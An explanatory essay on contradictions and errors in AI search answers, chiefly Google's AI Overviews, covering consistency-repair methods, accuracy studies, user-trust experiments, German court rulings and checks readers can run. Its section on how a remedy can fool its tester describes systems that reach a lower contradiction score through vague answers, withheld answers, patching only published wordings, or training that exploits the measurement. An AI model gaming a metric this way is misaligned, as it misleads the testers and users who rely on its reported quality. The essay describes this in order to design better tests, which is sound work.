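A system can also write a draft, answer several related questions, and look for conflicts before it shows an answer. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of this kind. One rule it describes, negation consistency, requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. Llama 2 70B broke this rule by answering "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether it is not.

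BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stores a model's answers and uses a program called a weighted MaxSAT solver to change those that clash with the others. The solver looks for the set of answers that satisfies the logical rules while giving up as little confidence as possible. Suppose a model produces these four statements about caffeine in pregnancy:

| Draft statement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 150 mg a day is safe | 0.55 |
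| 150 mg a day is unsafe | 0.60 |
| 180 mg a day is safe | 0.80 |
| The limit is 200 mg a day | 0.90 |

Keeping "unsafe" would require dropping the other three statements, whose confidence scores total 2.25. Dropping "unsafe" removes only 0.60, so the solver keeps "safe", even though the model gave "unsafe" a slightly higher score.

The related answers help only if most of them are right. If the model had wrongly used the 400 mg limit for healthy adults, the same procedure could overrule a correct warning about 300 mg. False statements can also be consistent with one another, so Cheng and colleagues go too far when they suggest that logical consistency lets people verify a model's correctness without complicated benchmarks. Each related question also takes more computing and may delay the answer.

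### Showing disagreement instead of one verdict

For some questions, a single verdict hides a real difference between authorities. A search box asked about 250 mg of caffeine a day could answer that this is above the NHS limit but below the 300 mg at which the World Health Organization recommends cutting down. That answer would stay correct whichever authority's page the system found first. The Con-RAG paper warns that training for agreement may remove legitimate differences between answers.

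But an answer doesn't need to mention every disagreement between web pages. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* rated the 144 websites that appeared most often in its results. Of the citations to those sites in AI Overviews, 17% were to social media or shopping sites, which the paper classed as low in credibility. Presenting a shop and a health service as two sides of a debate would make the answer more complete but less useful. Mentioning a disagreement between two limits would also be unhelpful when the question is about 150 mg, which is within both.

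It is unclear how readers would respond. The same researchers suspect that conflicting answers lead people to search again, delay decisions and lose trust, and they call for user studies to test this. They were concerned about two boxes that contradict each other without explanation. A single box that explained why the NHS and the World Health Organization differ might confuse readers less, but it would take longer to read.

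### Withholding the answer

A system that can't produce a reliable answer can show none. In their April 2025 searches, the same researchers found 157 AI Overviews that were in the page code but hidden from users, about 11% of those Google had generated. Some pages displayed a message that no Overview was available, and others showed nothing in its place.

| | Hidden Overviews | Visible Overviews |
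|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the featured snippet, where there was one | 31% | 67% |
| Low relevance to the question | 16% | About 1% |

The hidden answers were clearly worse on both measures, so Google was not hiding them at random. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and Google may therefore have been filtering by topic or content without checking for consistency. Nearly a third of the hidden answers agreed with the snippet, so Google probably hid some good ones too.

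About 104 of the 322 visible pairs were also inconsistent. Even if all 157 hidden Overviews had appeared with a snippet, about 108 of those pairs would have been inconsistent, so hiding them removed at most about half of the inconsistent pairs. The true share is probably much lower, because most results pages had no snippet.

The second case began in January 2026, when the Guardian reported misleading health advice in AI Overviews. One answer told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, advice that a charity called "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of Overviews were factual and helpful.

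The Guardian had also found Overviews that gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with liver disease could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. On 11 January, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the Overviews for two searches, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and one for the normal range for liver function tests.

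Slightly different wordings could still produce an Overview. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust gave the example of "lft reference range", which abbreviates "liver function test", as reported in Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). However, the news site Storyboard18 reported that none of the variations produced one when checked several hours after the Guardian's report. Google may have extended the removal, or the boxes may have appeared and disappeared by chance. Users could still put the same questions to AI Mode, so they may have been able to get the same answers there.

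Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). It also said it makes broad improvements when Overviews lack context, and takes action under its policies where appropriate. Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it blocked particular phrases or made a more general change.

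Google's defence may be partly correct, since a range copied from a good website can be accurate for some patients. But a consistency test would not have found this problem, because an Overview could give everyone the same range and leave out the same context every time.

### How a remedy can fool its tester

A lower contradiction rate doesn't necessarily mean better answers. After training on MuSiQue, Con-RAG's answers agreed 72% of the time, but only 25% were correct, even on a lenient measure. If it was no more accurate on the paraphrased questions, at least 47% of the answer pairs must have agreed without both answers being right. The equivalent figure before training was 36%, so training produced more correct answers but also more agreement on wrong ones.

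The researchers argue that consistent errors are better than unpredictable ones. That may be true for an engineer looking for the fault. But someone using a search engine can at least tell from two conflicting answers that something is wrong, and consistent errors remove that warning. The researchers also acknowledge that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

Vague answers score well on consistency because they contain too little to contradict each other. "Caffeine affects people differently, so speak to your midwife" would get a perfect score if it were given for every dose and every wording. Withholding answers can also improve the score. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of answers contradict each other, and the company hides 15 of those pairs along with 15 consistent ones. The contradiction rate falls from 20% to 7% (5 of the remaining 70), although no answer has improved.

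Training can also raise a score by exploiting a weakness in how it is measured. Yoon and colleagues compared their method with three others, two of which showed this problem. With one, the model changed its answer every time "not" appeared in a question like those it was trained on, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for one. With the other, the model nearly always gave the right type of answer but relied on a few stock replies. When "not" ruled out the stock reply, the model changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before training.

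Finally, a company may fix only the answers to questions that a tester or journalist has published. It may do this in good faith, since it is sensible to remove a dangerous answer quickly while engineers work on the cause. But repeating only the Guardian's two original searches would have made the fix look complete when "lft reference range" still produced an Overview.

### A check that is harder to fool

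The following results are invented. They compare two wordings of each of 100 questions with clear answers, half "safe" and half "unsafe". The last three columns use wordings the company has never seen.

| System | Contradictions, published wordings | Contradictions, fresh wordings | Correct answers | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 16% | 16% | 80% | 5% |
| Always says "unsafe" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
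| Withholds most answers | 2% | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Fixes only the published wordings | 2% | 16% | 80% | 5% |
| Improves generally | 6% | 7% | 91% | 5% |

The best system has the second-worst score for contradictions in published wordings. The system that calls everything unsafe has the best score in that column, so a tester who looked only there would choose it.

Fresh wordings should include new versions of the old questions and some entirely new questions. The tester should write them before the company makes the change and keep them private. Abbreviations such as "lft" are useful because they share few words with the full question.

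If a model rewords the questions, people have to check the results carefully. In the Con-RAG study, one model turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 37.0% to 27.4% when the paraphrasing model couldn't see the correct answer, but only to 36.4% when it could. Careless paraphrases could therefore make an effective remedy appear not to work.

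The tester should calculate accuracy both for all questions and for those that got a clear answer. The system that withholds most answers is right 95% of the time when it does answer, but it helps with only 38% of the questions. The tester should count missing boxes and vague replies separately because they need different fixes. It also helps to compare the old and new systems on the questions both answered, since a new system that withholds answers to the hardest questions will otherwise seem more accurate than the old one.

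The test must include at least some questions whose correct answer changes when the question does. Asking the caffeine question at 150 and 400 mg, in both "safe" and "unsafe" forms, reveals whether a system has become consistent by ignoring the number or giving the same answer every time.

A company can send each question to its old and new systems at the same time. Outsiders can't, so they need to run the same test before and after the change. They should include questions on a subject the fix wasn't meant to affect. Suppose a fix is aimed at health questions, and contradictions fall from 16% to 7% on health and from 14% to 11% on travel. The 3-point fall on travel suggests that a general update may have caused about a third of the 9-point improvement on health.

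With one pair of answers per question, detecting a fall from 16% to 7% takes about 190 questions in each round, by the same formula as for the number of runs. Using the same questions in both rounds usually reduces that number. The tester should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy, or rise in unanswered questions, would outweigh the gain in consistency. Another round a few weeks later would show whether removed answers had come back.

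Outside tests measure only the answers that the search box shows. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. A tester could show that a fix had halved the contradictions in answers about liver tests, but would need the company's data to learn how many people saw the old answers.

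## Deciding how far to trust an answer

If two people ask an AI answer box whether 150 mg of caffeine a day is safe during pregnancy, and one gets a yes and the other a no, at least one of the answers is wrong. A tester can therefore calculate a minimum error rate from the contradiction rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in two wordings each, and the two answers contradict each other for 12 of the questions. At least one answer in each of those 12 pairs is wrong, so at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least 6%, half the contradiction rate. The same rule works for more than two wordings if the tester averages over all the pairs. It applies only to strict contradictions, so a tester can't use it on the 32% of Overviews and featured snippets that didn't match.

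The rule often understates the errors. If a box answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, 48% of pairs of answers conflict, so the rule gives a minimum error rate of 24%. But at least 40% of the answers must be wrong, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". For a yes-or-no question asked many times, the share of the less common answer is therefore a better minimum.

An AI search box that rarely contradicts itself can still often be wrong. If it applied the 400 mg caffeine limit for healthy adults to pregnant women, it would give the same wrong answer, that 350 mg is safe, however the question was worded.

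Accuracy limits how often a box can contradict itself. A box that is right 91% of the time can contradict itself in at most 18% of pairs of answers. The rate could be zero if the box gets the same questions wrong in the same way each time. Finding the error rate requires comparing the answers with known facts.

### How accurate AI Overviews are

The New York Times commissioned the best-known comparison of this kind from Oumi, an AI start-up. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times's April article, the analysis covered 4,326 Google searches. Oumi found that 85% of Overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions for testing language models.

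Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that a program typed each question into Google and saved the Overview and the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the answer with the correct one, and Oumi's own model checked every claim in the Overview against the cited passages. Oumi left out Overviews whose cited passages it couldn't locate, so the 91% describes only the remaining 1,609. The excluded Overviews may have been more accurate or less so.

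Oumi could assess only 158 questions with both versions of Gemini.

| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The fall in errors, from about 17 questions to about 9, could be chance, but the rise in unsupported claims, from 37% to 56%, is too large to be. Those percentages are shares of all the answers, not of the correct answers as the Star reports. Among correct answers alone, the figures are about 42% and 60%.

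One unsupported detail is enough to put an Overview in the unsupported group, even though the detail may be true. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may use parts of a page outside the cited passage, or pages that Google doesn't list. Still, a reader who opens the links can't confirm such a detail.

Bad sources can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview gave 1987, although the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of its three sources, a Facebook page didn't give the date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years. Another Overview was wrong even though its source was good. It said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him among its members.

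The article adds that identical searches made seconds apart can produce a correct answer and a wrong one, but it doesn't report how often this happened. Oumi's results also can't show the effect of rewording, because SimpleQA has only one version of each question.

### Google's objections to the test

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. A spokesperson also criticised using one AI to grade another (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*).

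The wrong answers in SimpleQA probably don't account for most of the errors. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. The comparison covers the models, not Overviews, but it suggests that faulty questions explain at most a few of the 9 points.

The objection to AI grading is weaker for accuracy than for citations. A model can check fairly easily whether an answer gives the right year, but it is harder to check whether a passage supports every claim. Webb describes a hand check of only 25 accurate Overviews.

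Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid". OpenAI chose questions that had caused errors in its older models, so these are probably harder than most searches. But each has a single undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, which isn't true of many questions about health or money, so it is unclear whether Overviews make more or fewer errors in ordinary use than on these questions.

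Sap also defended the study's approach, saying that outsiders can test Overviews only through the normal search page and that independent tests are needed to avoid conflicts of interest. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, pointed out that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. Google has published a test in which Gemini 3, working alone, gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and says that Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

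The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour deserves less weight than the 91% accuracy figure. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so a 9% error rate would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search returned an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do, which gives about 26 million. Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% of trending searches did, which would give about 7 million. All three estimates apply an error rate from difficult trivia questions to every kind of search.

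### Newer figures from Common Sense Media

*Google Search* (2026) is a report by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology and entertainment for families. From 19 May to 1 July 2026, its researchers tested AI Overviews and AI Mode using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and recorded more than 2,600 interactions. The institute that did the work receives money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it evaluates.

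| Share of good answers | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, such as who holds an office, answered correctly | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the previous few days, fully accurate | About 75% | About 75% |
| False assumption in the question, corrected | About 50% | About 80% |

The figures for known facts are close to Oumi's, although the questions differed and the tests were run months later. About nine correct answers in ten is therefore a reasonable estimate for simple factual questions in the first half of 2026.

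Overviews did much worse when a question assumed something false. When the researchers asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, an Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. This is a good reason to avoid questions like "Why is 150 mg of caffeine harmful during pregnancy?"

When the researchers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed in ways they considered material, such as in accuracy, depth or perspective. These differing answers didn't always contradict each other. If they had, at least 21.5% of the answers would have been wrong, but the researchers rated 92% of history answers as adequate or better. In their example, one answer about the first accurate world map concentrated on European mapmakers and another covered a wider range. A pupil would learn different things from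 each, but both could be largely true.

Common Sense Media gave Google's AI search features its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk", mainly because of how they responded to children in danger. AI Overviews recognised and responded to 71% of explicit statements about suicide but only about half of indirect ones. This gap suggests that people who describe a problem less plainly are less likely to get help, though it doesn't measure sensitivity to phrasing alone, because the indirect statements were not rewordings of the explicit ones. AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral in 96% of cases involving suicidal thoughts.

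Google saw a draft of the assessment and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Common Sense Media had not checked those changes before publication.

### Why one search hides the problem

Someone who types a question once can't tell from the page what answer another wording would have produced. Common Sense Media reported that good and poor answers to its history questions had the same formatting, citation style and confident tone. A strange web address or an obviously irrelevant page can warn readers about a poor search result, but an Overview puts material from every source into the same format.

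The ordinary search results can sometimes reveal a mistake in the AI answer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but Punwasi noticed a headline directly below it that referred to the death.

Many people don't look much further than the AI summary. Chandler reports Pew Research Center figures, published in July 2025, in which people using Google opened an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary. Summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since they appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

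Confident language also discourages checking. Ortiz describes an experiment from Sap's research in which participants saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an AI reply. Nearly 90% relied on the reply when it opened with certainty, while about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when it opened with doubt.

### How people respond to links and conflicting answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. They took answers from real AI Overviews for nine searches, including whether stricter gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants saw the same information either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results and rated how far they trusted it.

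On average, participants trusted the information less when they believed AI had produced it. This was the study's least secure result, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when the researchers checked their analysis with another method.

Links had a clearer effect. Adding references raised trust in the AI answers, and invalid or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Highlighting the model's uncertainty in colour lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting marked passages where the model was confident. Showing readers the model's uncertainty might therefore also lower their trust in its correct answers. People who trusted the AI answers more spent less time evaluating them, although this comparison was not randomised.

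In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people's trust in a single answer changes when it contains a contradiction. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and some of the explanations for the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

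Participants adopted Theta's wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still did so 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Only three of the questions had self-contradictory explanations, which the researchers had not assigned at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a similar pattern, also with answers from Theta. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines agreed with 57% of the inconsistent responses.

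Separate answers that disagree may have less effect. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing participants several responses at once had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they considered the system. In interviews, participants said reliability was harder to judge from a single response, and some compared the responses to check them. But they didn't always treat disagreement as a bad sign, and some variation made the system seem more knowledgeable. That reaction is sensible for holiday suggestions, but not when one answer says a dose is safe and another says the same dose is unsafe.

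None of these experiments tested people who searched twice with different wordings and got opposite answers, so it is unclear how many would change their minds, search again or keep the answer they preferred.

### The Munich ruling on responsibility

Google generally puts a note under an Overview warning that AI can make mistakes. In 2026, a German court had to decide whether Google is responsible for the content of an Overview even though readers can check it.

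On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted two publishing companies an interim injunction (LG München I, 2026). Searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews accusing the publishers of practices such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

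The search invited a negative answer, and the publishers said that Google's autocomplete suggested this search when someone entered the company name. Google did not dispute this. Someone who did not suspect fraud could therefore have followed the suggestion and read an Overview that began with "Yes". By the time of the judgment, the same kind of search returned a different Overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

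Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and that readers could check the links. The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement because it made new claims that readers could understand without opening anything else. The fact that readers could disprove a statement through further research did not normally remove liability for it. It was also not enough that the disputed text had disappeared, because the system could generate the same claims again.

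The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It bars Google from making particular claims about two companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected part of the publishers' application. The ruling rests on German law protecting a company's reputation. It doesn't establish that a reader can recover damages after following bad medical advice, or require Google to give consistent answers to two wordings of the same question.

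The Munich ruling is not final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal, and no decision on an appeal appears to have been published since.

Another German court has taken a different view of Overviews. On 1 June, in LG Berlin II (2026), the Regional Court of Berlin II rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search content about imitation scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, the Berlin court expected users to recognise the text as a summary of other websites. The court therefore did not treat the summary as the search company's own commercial communication. The legal claims were different, so both decisions could stand, but they conflict on how an ordinary reader understands an AI answer.

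### Checking an answer that matters

The following checks take a few minutes and are for questions where a wrong answer could cause harm or cost a lot of money. Most searches don't need them. The example is "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy?"

1. **Ask the opposite.** Start a new search for "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day unsafe during pregnancy?" A follow-up question won't do, because the system remembers the first one. Compare what the two answers state about 150 mg, since a correct pair will have "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
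2. **Change the number.** Search again with an amount that is almost certainly too high, such as 600 mg. If the box approves that as well, it may be ignoring the number or using the wrong limit.
3. **Open the cited page.** Find the sentence that gives the limit. Check who published it, whether it is up to date and whether it applies to pregnancy. If the page doesn't contain the claim, the link gives no reason to believe it.
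4. **Take any disagreement to an authority.** For caffeine, this could be the health service's own page, a midwife or a pharmacist. Repeating the search and going with the majority is not a substitute, because the more common answer may be the wrong one.

Someone with time for only one check should open the page, since an official source can settle the question without the Overview. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but didn't open them, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. Most of those who opened a source still answered incorrectly, so it is important to find the relevant sentence and compare it with the Overview.

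Matching answers to two wordings of a question are weaker evidence than they seem. If a search box answers "safe" 90% of the time when a question about a dose is worded one way and 60% of the time when it is worded another, 58% of people who try each wording once will get the same answer twice and see no sign that the wording matters.

Agreement also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Suppose a box gets 9% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If its errors on the two wordings were unrelated, only about 1% of matching answers would be wrong, so agreement would be very reassuring. But suppose that 8 of every 100 questions always get the wrong answer, perhaps because the box relies on a bad page, and the remaining errors are random. About 8% of matching answers would then be wrong, so the second search would reduce the risk by less than 1 percentage point.

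Pratik Verma, who runs the AI company Okahu, advised readers of the New York Times article, "Never trust one source." Two wordings of a question typed into the same search engine may count as only one source. For example, Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and put himself at the top of the results. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited the championship. Rewording the question would probably have produced the same answer from the same post.
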